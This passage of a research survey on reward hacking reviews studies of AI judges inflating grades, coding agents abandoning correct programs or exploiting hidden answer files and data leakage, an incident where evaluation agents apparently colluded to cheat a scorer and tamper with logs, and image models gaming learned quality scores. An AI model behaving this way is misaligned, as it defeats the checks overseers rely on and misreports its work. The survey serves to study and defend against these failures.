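In one sample run, a student had written about walking to school through wind and heavy rain. After the first rewrite, the judge raised the grade for details from 5 to 8, although the author had mostly rephrased sentences and added almost no new facts. The second rewrite made the rain "torrential" and added a moral about leadership, and the grade rose to 9. The author then returned nearly the same text and the grade fell to 7, so individual grades were noisy as well as inflated.

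The loop seems to have caused the inflation. The researchers also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the preceding conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. They then varied how many previous rounds they showed the author and the judge. When both saw the same number, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the author and judge saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

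This is surprising, because with a mismatch either the author or the judge saw more history than when both saw a single round. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model that read the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author drifts towards essays that the judge overrates. They did not test this explanation directly, and with only 23 essays per setting, they could have missed a moderate gap.

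The experiment does not show whether grading each draft with a judge that has not seen the conversation would work as a simple remedy, because the fresh judge had no influence on the rewriting. Like Uber's final check, it might become less reliable if it did.

GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and humans gave its later drafts higher scores. This counts somewhat against the claim that scale does not help, although Pan, He and colleagues compared only two models, both now old.

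### Newer models

Recent models still change correct work to satisfy a wrong test. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave coding models wrong feedback. In one example, a model wrote a correct program, but two of the four public tests were wrong. When the system reported that the program had failed one of these, the model changed it to pass, and the new version failed most of the 16 hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models abandoned correct programs, sometimes by hard-coding the wrong answer. Training on examples with wrong feedback made models more robust but did not eliminate the problem. This behavior need not involve deception, since the model may simply have trusted the test. An image agent that revised its work to satisfy a mistaken checker would fail in the same way.

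In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution to a Wordle puzzle. Because they knew where the shortcuts were, software could record every use without a model to judge what had happened. The agents hacked in 17.2% of runs, averaged over twelve models and four types of shortcut. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%. Most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder. An explicit ban reduced hacking in all five models tested but did not eliminate it.

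Memory made hacking persist when three models played series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier ones. Once a model had used the hidden solution, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this addictive, but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found the file can remember where it is. Either way, an agent that carries notes from one job to the next can keep repeating a hack it found by chance, without any training.

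Earlier training still affects how readily an agent takes a shortcut. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited the test environment in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for the other. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The benchmark's smallest rates also need caution, because some task families have reported rates as low as 0.3%, but each family has only 60 steps (ten instances of six steps each), so a single exploit would be 1.7%. The large difference between the DeepSeek models is harder to dismiss, and it appeared in all four task families.

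### BaitBench

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a task that resembles real machine-learning research. Each agent received training data, a public test set, a program to edit and an evaluator that it could run but not change. It had to get the best score it could on the public test set, revising and re-scoring its program until time ran out. The public test set included the correct answers, but the agent could use them only through the evaluator. The researchers also kept a held-out test set that the agents never saw.

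The shortcuts were in the data. In one task, several rows came from the same source, which could be a user or a device, and the target was

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ holds the 50 features of a row and $b_e$ is an offset specific to source $e$, which no feature predicts. An honest model learns $\beta$. An agent can do better on the public test set by averaging the targets of the four training rows from the same source. About 40% of the variation in $y$ comes from the features, 40% from the offsets and 20% from noise. The honest model's typical error is therefore about $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$ standard deviations, while averaging the four targets reduces it to about $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.2/4} = 0.50$. On the held-out set every source is new, so there are no matching training rows to average.

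The second task had no source labels, but the training data contained near-copies of every public test row with exactly the same target. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no legitimate method could reliably exceed 50% accuracy, and the right response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

Each agent completed 180 runs, covering every combination of the three tasks, three data sizes, ten variants and two prompts. Under the basic prompt, the agent only had to seek the best score. The other prompt added a validity rule that gains from leakage, duplication or overlapping sources did not count, and it required the agent to discard such solutions and report the problem. Two language models then used the agent's record and its scores on both test sets to judge whether each submitted solution was reward hacking.

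| Agent | Basic prompt | With validity rule | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

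Kimi's low hacking rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Rates also varied widely by type of task, from 82.5% with overlapping sources and 72.5% with near-copies to 16.3% when there was nothing to learn.

The figures for the basic prompt probably overstate misconduct. The agents were told to minimise error, and the basic prompt did not forbid using the source labels. A data scientist who expected the same customers to return would readily use those labels. Under their instructions, the judges also counted cases where ordinary optimisation happened to settle on a flawed proxy. Such cases fit this report's definition of reward hacking, but they are little evidence of whether the agent was ignoring anyone's wishes.

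Reward hacking is harder to excuse in the runs with the validity rule, because the prompt listed overlapping sources and duplicates as invalid. The rule lowered the average rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of that came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while the other six agents' rates fell by about 3 points on average. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, though that could be chance. In a smaller test, the researchers asked agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, reward hacking occurred in 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

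The rule had a clearer effect on what agents wrote about their solutions. Prasad and colleagues looked at matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked under both prompts. Agents explicitly questioned the validity of their method in 9.7% of these cases under the basic prompt and 26.5% with the rule, but they still submitted the result. Such an admission would help a person reading the report, but a loop that selects solutions by score alone would still promote the solution.

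Instructions have worked better in other experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that a written list of principles against reward hacking worked well for coding agents, although its authors expect the effect to weaken over long contexts. Instructions may work better when the hack is easier to recognise. Opening a file of hidden answers is an obvious breach, while averaging the targets of similar rows looks like normal modelling. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of shortcut under the same instructions.

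The judges' verdicts seem reasonably reliable on the main point. The judges agreed with each other in 93.6% of runs, and a third model from a different developer produced a similar overall rate, 59.5%. They were less reliable on difficult cases, where each matched the human label in 19 of 25. On the two tasks with a real signal, every solution judged to be a hack performed worse on the held-out set.

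### The scorer as an object of study

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation directed much of their effort at the scorer itself, whereas BaitBench agents could not alter their evaluator. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, cooperated to cheat, and the episode included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR, a research nonprofit, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

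Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the attack, as the investigators reconstructed it, was meant to find out how the scorer worked.

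This strategy would make sense because an answer key helps only with the questions it covers, while knowledge of the scorer could help with every question. Some of the problems were also impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), so cheating was the only way to get credit for them.

The evidence about the agents' motive is indirect. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read the records, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also restricted the investigation to one week of activity. Still, the agents spent days trying to get cheats accepted, which supports the basic finding whatever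 their exact motive. An instruction not to cheat is not enough to protect a scorer that agents can probe for days.

### Repairing evaluators with the agents' exploits

One response is to have agents attack an evaluator deliberately, then fix the flaws they expose. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, applied this to *verifiers*, programs that check an agent's finished work and award credit. They began by asking three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without seeing the verifiers' code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. One of these tasks required agents to set up a virtual display so that a system command listed three screen resolutions. Agents passed by replacing the command with a script that printed the three resolutions.

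The repair process starts by moving the verifier into a separate environment and copying over only the files it needs to check. A model then tries to cheat, with full access to the verifier's code. If it succeeds, another model uses the exploit to write a patch, and the first model tries again on the patched version. The cycle of attacks and patches runs for up to 15 rounds on the main set of tasks.

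A patch can stop cheating by rejecting almost every solution, so each patch must pass three checks. A reviewer checks that the patch has not weakened the tests or changed what the task requires. The system replays known honest solutions, which must still pass. Finally, a model attempts the task from scratch without cheating. In one case, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a file that a new honest solution needed. The fresh attempt exposed the fault, and the fixing model restored the file.

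The researchers used relatively weak models for the repairs and stronger ones for the final test to imitate a developer preparing for next year's agents. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded before and after the whole process. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful attacker in most comparisons.

| Task collection | Honest attempts | Cheating, code hidden | Cheating, code visible |
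|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 command-line tasks) | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53 program-optimisation tasks) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| SETA (155 automatically generated tasks) | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |

The repairs held fairly well against attackers that could not read the verifier's code, but much less well against those that could. Much of their protection therefore depends on keeping the code secret, and secrecy can fail. An agent that works out how its scorer operates, as the OpenAI agents tried to do, gains some of the same advantage as an attacker that can read the code.

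Zeng and colleagues also report that Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks with the code hidden, and that after repair all three attempts failed on 201 of them. Three attempts are a weak test of any single task, because even if each had a one-in-five chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. Attackers in these experiments were also explicitly told to cheat, so the rates measure their ability to cheat, not how often they would do so unprompted.

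Thaman's benchmark provides some evidence on how agents behave when they are not told to look for exploits. Stricter checks, randomised intermediate outputs and reduced file access cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. These defences were simpler, and most of the agents were weaker.

Honest solutions mostly continued to pass in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. For all three strong models, the success rate on honest attempts stayed within about two percentage points on Terminal Bench and KernelBench. It changed more on SETA, falling from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the researchers counted an honest attempt as successful whenever the verifier awarded credit, so some of the original successes may have been unprompted cheats. If so, part of the fall is an improvement.

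The gates were essential to this result. When the researchers removed all three on Terminal Bench, Opus 5's success on honest attempts fell to 71.2%. Its success at cheating with the code visible was 57.5%, compared with 63.1% with the gates in place. The version without gates would therefore have looked better if the repairs were judged only by how many attacks they stopped, even though it rejected more honest work. The number of attacks stopped is itself a proxy score, and the repair loop needs honest solutions as a check on it.

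BaitBench's shortcuts existed because the public test set shared sources and near-copies with the training data. Repairing the evaluator would not have removed them, since it calculated the public score correctly and the agents had no need to tamper with it. A defence against such shortcuts has to change the data, for example by scoring agents on sources they have never seen.

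## Image generators trained on learned quality scores

Researchers who train image generators with reinforcement learning rely mostly on learned scores, much as Uber uses models to grade its edits. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes an early failure. The researchers trained an image model on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with a vision-language model called LLaVA as the judge. The image model learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

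LLaVA had treated the lettering as evidence of what the picture showed, a weakness that typographic attacks exploit. This is a clear case of reward hacking because the picture received a high score without showing what the prompt asked for. Black and colleagues give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often the model produced such pictures.

### How the training works

The model in this experiment was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, 50 in this case. Each step includes some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different pictures. When the picture is finished, the evaluator gives it a reward $r(x_0, c)$, where $x_0$ is the picture and $c$ the prompt. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

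$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image with $t$ steps to go, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next, slightly cleaner version. The update makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more likely. Black and colleagues first subtracted the average reward for the same prompt from each picture's reward, so the steps that led to a below-average picture become less likely. They then generated 256 new images and repeated the process.

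The evaluator gives one score for the whole picture, without identifying which part raised or lowered it. If a bit of lettering caused LLaVA to output a description of six turtles, the update reinforced the lettering along with everything else in the picture.

Other rewards in the same experiments had side effects too. A reward for images that compress badly eventually led the model to produce pure noise. Another reward measured how closely LLaVA's description of an image matched the prompt. With prompts about animals doing things like washing dishes, this reward made the pictures more accurate but also more like cartoons. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and relied on a person inspecting the images to pick the last version of each model before they deteriorated.

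### Preference, detection and a judge's answers

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different rewards affect the same generator, Janus-Pro. It builds an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. Each token takes the place of a denoising step, and the training otherwise follows the same logic. They trained the model for about 3,000 steps with each of three rewards, and with one combination.

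The Human Preference Score (HPS) predicts which pictures people would prefer. It comes from a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fine-tuned on human preferences between pictures. The score mostly captures visual appeal.

GDino, short for Grounding DINO, is an object detector. It looks for the objects named in the prompt, so a recognisable but badly drawn chair can still count as a chair.

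ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and the reward is computed from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. In principle it can check anything the prompt mentions, but prompts rarely specify ordinary details, such as that a tennis racket should be straight.

### What each reward did to the pictures

Training with HPS first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated, unrealistic images with less accurate objects. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while measures of composition and of agreement with the prompt fell. Shortly after about 1,200 steps, the metric values began to collapse, so Hong and colleagues plotted only the run up to that point. They do not say whether the HPS score also collapsed. If this proxy score fell too, the late failure was unstable training rather than reward hacking.

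The GDino and ORM rewards pushed the model towards simple scenes with the object in the centre. Both scores rose, but the pictures became less varied and less realistic, and measures of human preference and image quality fell. Three other evaluators showed no consistent improvement under any of the rewards.

Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains but did not remove the saturated colours, because training still favoured improvements in HPS. Adding scores together also cannot help with a fault that none of them measures.

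Hong and colleagues found such faults in all four settings, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body with a bear's head. They call these faults structural artifacts and describe them as a universal pattern of reward hacking.

### The paired test

To check whether the scores could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A score is correct on a pair if it rates the clean image higher. A tie counts as half, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

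| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (quality and prompt match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
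| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the flawed image higher (0.290) than the clean one (0.227). GDino scored both 0.9.

The existing scores failed in different ways. HPS did about as well as a coin toss, given that chance alone would move a result on 202 pairs by three or four points. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, which provides no training signal for preferring either one. When their scores differed, they rated the clean image higher about three times in four. MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score rated the flawed image higher in about 60% of pairs, so training on them might encourage artifacts.

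This weakens the claim that the artifacts were reward hacking. On this evidence, the three scores used in training failed to penalize artifacts but did not reward them. Hong and colleagues also do not report how often people found artifacts before and after training, so the untrained model may have produced just as many. Their own artifact measure showed no meaningful improvement under any existing reward, which shows that training didn't fix the problem but doesn't show that training caused it. The oversaturated colours are a better example of hacking, because they came with a rising HPS score.

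### ArtifactReward

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose an additional reward for images without artifacts. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, which they did not retrain. They first asked the model, in one line, whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure then collected images that the model had misclassified, generated explanations of the errors, rewrote the question and kept the best versions for the next round. About 200 labelled images were enough for this procedure. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

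The reward is the probability of the answer "no", relative to "yes":

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

This reward reached 80% in the paired test. The paper does not describe the pairs as separate from the images used to tune the question, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

Training with ArtifactReward provides the stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues added it to each setting and to T2I-R1, an existing method that already combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a question-answering model. They then tested the models on a benchmark from *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The total score, WiScore, weights these grades at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, without and with ArtifactReward.

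| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | WiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| HPS | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| GDino | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.38 |
| ORM | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.40 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.40 |
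| T2I-R1 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.40 |

Realism improved in every setting. Aesthetic quality fell only in the three settings that include HPS, which is consistent with ArtifactReward removing some of the exaggerated colour that HPS had encouraged. It's debatable whether this is a real loss, since GPT-4o may also overrate strong colour.

The gain in WiScore was smallest for T2I-R1, the largest ensemble, at about 0.01, compared with about 0.05 for GDino alone. Combining several scores therefore seems to help, even though none was designed to detect artifacts. But adding ArtifactReward to the ensemble still raised realism from 0.49 to 0.56, so one targeted score could partly correct what the ensemble had missed.

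### Better than the untrained model

All the supposedly hacked models in the table beat the untrained model on every measure. HPS training raised the realism grade from 0.36 to 0.45, although Hong and colleagues describe its images as unrealistic. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking occurs only if the optimised model does worse on the true aim than the model it started from. If WISE measured the true aim, none of these models would meet this definition.

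The larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro gave a different result. HPS training lowered its consistency from 0.43 to 0.42 and its realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while aesthetic quality rose from 0.55 to 0.65. The total fell from 0.469 to 0.451. This fits the definition of reward hacking, to the extent that the benchmark can be trusted. GDino training left the total unchanged, and the other settings improved it.

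Model size may explain the contrast. The small model started with such poor images that a crude push towards attractive pictures improved almost everything. The larger one had less room to improve and more quality to lose. This would also match the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found for language models, but it is only a guess from two model sizes. Hong and colleagues don't say which point in training the benchmarked HPS model came from, and a model taken just before the collapse could score very differently from one taken after it.

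Beating the untrained model is also a low standard. A realism score of 0.45 is better than the untrained model's 0.36 but well below the 0.58 that was achievable. For the small model, "narrow optimisation" therefore describes the evidence better than "reward hacking", because training improved the images but partly optimised for features nobody wanted.

The other problem is that Niu and colleagues designed WISE to test whether image models can use knowledge about the world. Many of its 1,000 prompts describe something without naming it. For example, the model has to work out that the plant people often give on Mother's Day is a carnation. When Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to name the target directly, the small Janus-Pro's WiScore rose from 0.26 to 0.60. HPS training raised it by only 0.08. So the total score depends much more on whether the model understands what to draw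 than on how well it draws it.

The weights have the same effect. An image with perfect consistency and aesthetic quality but a realism grade of zero would still receive 0.8 out of 1, so bent rackets and extra limbs can lower the total by at most 0.2 unless they also make GPT-4o reduce the other grades. The aesthetic grade also partly rewards what HPS rewards. It accounts for about 29% of the small model's improvement under HPS, although its weight is only 0.1.

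WISE is a reasonable benchmark for its own purpose. Niu and colleagues report that WiScore agreed with human judgements better than other automatic metrics, and that the ranking of models hardly changed with other weights or other judges. But those checks compared models from different teams, not versions of one model trained towards whatever automatic scores overrate. Absolute scores also need care because they can differ between papers. Niu and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro 0.35, while Hong and colleagues give the same untrained model 0.47. That difference is larger than the change any of the training methods made to the model's score.

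Two other benchmarks in the paper gave mixed results. On one that measures faithfulness to reality and to the prompt, HPS training lowered the score slightly at both model sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854. On the other, it raised the small model's score and lowered the large model's, as on WISE. Human ratings of the trained models' images would be stronger evidence than another automatic benchmark, but Hong and colleagues report none.

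### GARDO's selective penalty

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, December 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and applies the KL penalty only to images whose proxy scores seem too high. The usual penalty also applies to images that fully deserve their high scores, which slows learning when the reference model is bad at the task.

To find them, it compares the proxy score $\tilde R$ with two other reward models, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. These use different scales, so GARDO converts each score into a win rate $w$, roughly the share of other images in the batch that this image beats. The measure of suspicion for image $x^i$ is

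$$\mathcal{U}(x^i) = w\big(\tilde R(x^i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_n(x^i)\big),$$

where $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$ are the other reward models and $K = 2$. Suppose the proxy ranks an image above 95% of the batch, while the other models rank it above 20% and 30%. Then $\mathcal{U} = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, which would probably put it among the suspicious images. He and colleagues call this quantity uncertainty, but it measures disagreement in one direction only: an image that the proxy underrates gets a negative value. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest values, and this share adjusts during training.

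GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model after 100 training steps, or sooner if the two drift too far apart. The penalty then limits sudden changes without tying the model to its original abilities.

GARDO's third component protects variety. The system generates 24 images for each prompt and compares their rewards. If an image scores above the group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage, the amount by which training reinforces it, by its distance from the most similar image in the group. A high-scoring image that closely resembles another therefore gets little reinforcement. Images below the average get no such adjustment, so the model can't gain by producing unusual images that score badly.

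He and colleagues report a simpler fix as well. The standard algorithm, GRPO, calculates the advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in score. If half the images in a group score 0.501 and the other half 0.499, their advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1. Removing the division reduced the damage to image quality but did not prevent it.

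The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two proxy scores. One measures how accurately the image renders requested text. The other, GenEval, uses an object detector to check properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3, a newer model of human preference, is a useful outside check because it was not used in training or in choosing which images to penalise.

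| Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text rendering, 600 steps** | | | |
| Untrained | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| **GenEval, 2,000 steps** | | | |
| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
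| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the model reached high proxy scores with noisy images and blurred backgrounds. GARDO learned about as fast and kept most of the quality, but on GenEval its HPSv3 score ended below the untrained model's and well below that of the run with a uniform penalty. He and colleagues also list the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among their "unseen" metrics, but these models select images for the penalty, so good results on them are weaker evidence.

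A test with another training algorithm suggests that training longer with a uniform penalty improves one score but lowers another. Tripling the number of steps to 1,200 raised GenEval from 0.72 to 0.90, but HPSv3 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 400 steps, with HPSv3 at 12.2. With GARDO, however, diversity fell to 14.6 in that test, a third below the untrained model, so its protection for diversity did not always work.

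GARDO also improved results on a counting task like the one where LLaVA failed. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the model produced ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for training without a penalty and 1% for the untrained model. For eleven objects, the figures were 18%, 15% and 1%. The evaluator was a detector that counts objects, so the model could not earn credit by writing the number in the image, as it did in the turtle picture.

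### Gaming the added reward

ArtifactReward is also a learned score, so adding it to the training objective exposes it to the same pressure as HPS. It rated the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so it misses some artifacts, and training could make those more common. The judge is also instructed to ignore deliberate artistic styles, and a generator could exploit this by moving towards cartoons, where a bent racket looks intentional. In experiments by Black and colleagues, generated animals drifted towards cartoons without any reward for style. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that LLaVA might recognise simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily.

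The results from Hong and colleagues show no sign of this. A move to cartoons should lower the realism grade on WISE, which measures how closely an image resembles a photograph, but that grade rose in every setting. On the faithfulness benchmark, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the small model's score from 0.76 to 0.93, so the improvement is not limited to ArtifactReward's own score. But both evaluators are also models, and automatic judges often make the same mistakes, as the studies of text judges found. A harder test would continue training long after the ArtifactReward score levelled off, with people counting the artifacts at regular intervals.

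GARDO is less exposed in one respect, because a high Aesthetic Score or ImageReward only spares an image a penalty and adds nothing to its reward. But an image that exploits a flaw to raise all three scores would still pass as excellent. The paired test suggests that this could easily happen with structural artifacts, since the Aesthetic Score was right in only 42% of pairs and ImageReward in 68%. Replacing them with ArtifactReward might work better, but neither paper tries this.

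The resets create a slower risk because each new reference model inherits whatever the current model has learned, including any exploit that got past the check. The penalty then no longer discourages that behaviour. When He and colleagues extended the text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. These declines are small but consistent with accumulating errors.

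Another option is to make the existing score harder to exploit. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this without retraining the reward model, by flattening the score so that it responds less sharply to small changes in the image or in the reward model's parameters. This should help when an almost invisible pattern raises the score a lot. It seems less likely to help when the score favours a broad, visible feature, as HPS does with saturated colour.

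*PAST* (August 2026) adds rewards during the intermediate denoising steps so that less depends on the final score, and supports this with example images. It still describes reward hacking in these models as unresolved. Part of the difficulty is that the evaluator has no original image for comparison, as with Instacart's generated pictures. In photo editing, rewards can compare an edit with its source.

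## Photo editors that learn to change nothing, and rewards that prevent it

A reward that compares an edited photo with its source can measure whether the editor carried out the instruction and whether it left everything else alone. These aims conflict because every edit risks changing something it should have preserved. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Your Critic* that averaging the two scores led an editor to return its input almost unchanged.

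### An average that favours the untouched photo

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editing model. Their reward model, FIRM-Edit-8B, graded each edit from 1 to 5 on execution (how accurately it followed the instruction) and on consistency (how well it preserved whatever the instruction did not mention). Training converted both grades to a scale from 0 to 1. With $E$ for execution and $C$ for consistency, the first reward was

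$$R = 0.5E + 0.5C.$$

An untouched photo has an execution score of 0 and a consistency score of 1, so its reward is 0.50. A modest edit with an execution score of 0.4 and a consistency score of 0.5 gets only 0.45. An edit gets a higher reward than the untouched photo only if $E > 1 - C$. Copying is also easy to learn because the same behaviour gives perfect consistency for every photo and instruction, while good execution requires a different edit each time.

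Zhao and colleagues first tried raising the weight on execution to 0.6. The untouched photo then earns 0.40 and the modest edit 0.44, so the order is right in this case. But a slightly weaker edit, with an execution score of 0.3 and the same consistency, earns 0.38 and still loses. They then replaced the sum with a product:

$$R = E\,(0.6 + 0.4C).$$

Now the untouched photo scores 0 and the modest edit scores 0.32. Any edit that carries out some of the instruction scores higher than no edit, and consistency counts only to the extent that the edit does what the user asked.

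The table shows how the trained editors performed on two public benchmarks. GEdit-Bench scores are out of 10 and ImgEdit scores out of 5.

| Reward | Instruction following (GEdit) | Image quality (GEdit) | Overall (GEdit) | Overall (ImgEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| $0.5E + 0.5C$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| $0.6E + 0.4C$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
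| $E\,(0.6 + 0.4C)$ | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The editor trained on the plain average almost stopped following instructions, yet it scored highest in the table on image quality because an untouched photo contains no editing errors. A team that tracked only image quality would have chosen this editor.

The arithmetic does not fully explain the collapse. The editor was already competent before this training, and a good edit that scores 0.8 on both counts averages 0.80, well above the 0.50 for an untouched photo. If training had steadily raised the reward from there, the reward should not have ended at 0.50. Zhao and colleagues call the result severe reward hacking, but they also report that the reward rose consistently during training only with the product. Part of the failure may therefore have been unstable training, in which case the proxy score fell along with the quality of the edits.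 The product still removed the credit that the average gave for leaving a photo unchanged.

In these experiments, the formula mattered much more than the choice of judge. FIRM-Edit-8B was closer to human grades than Qwen3-VL-8B, the general-purpose model it was built from. Its average error was 0.53 points on execution and 0.73 on consistency, compared with 0.66 and 1.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, apparently with the product formula, lowered the overall GEdit score only from 7.84 to 7.69, while using FIRM-Edit-8B with the plain average lowered it to 1.06.

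The product can score a damaging edit above a careful one. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but ruins everything else ($E = 1$, $C = 0$) earns 0.60, while an edit that half-follows the instruction and damages nothing earns 0.50. The average would have given them 0.50 and 0.75. The product therefore keeps the editor from changing too little partly by tolerating more damage than the average does. If preservation is a guardrail, as faithfulness is for food photos, the system also needs a minimum consistency score.

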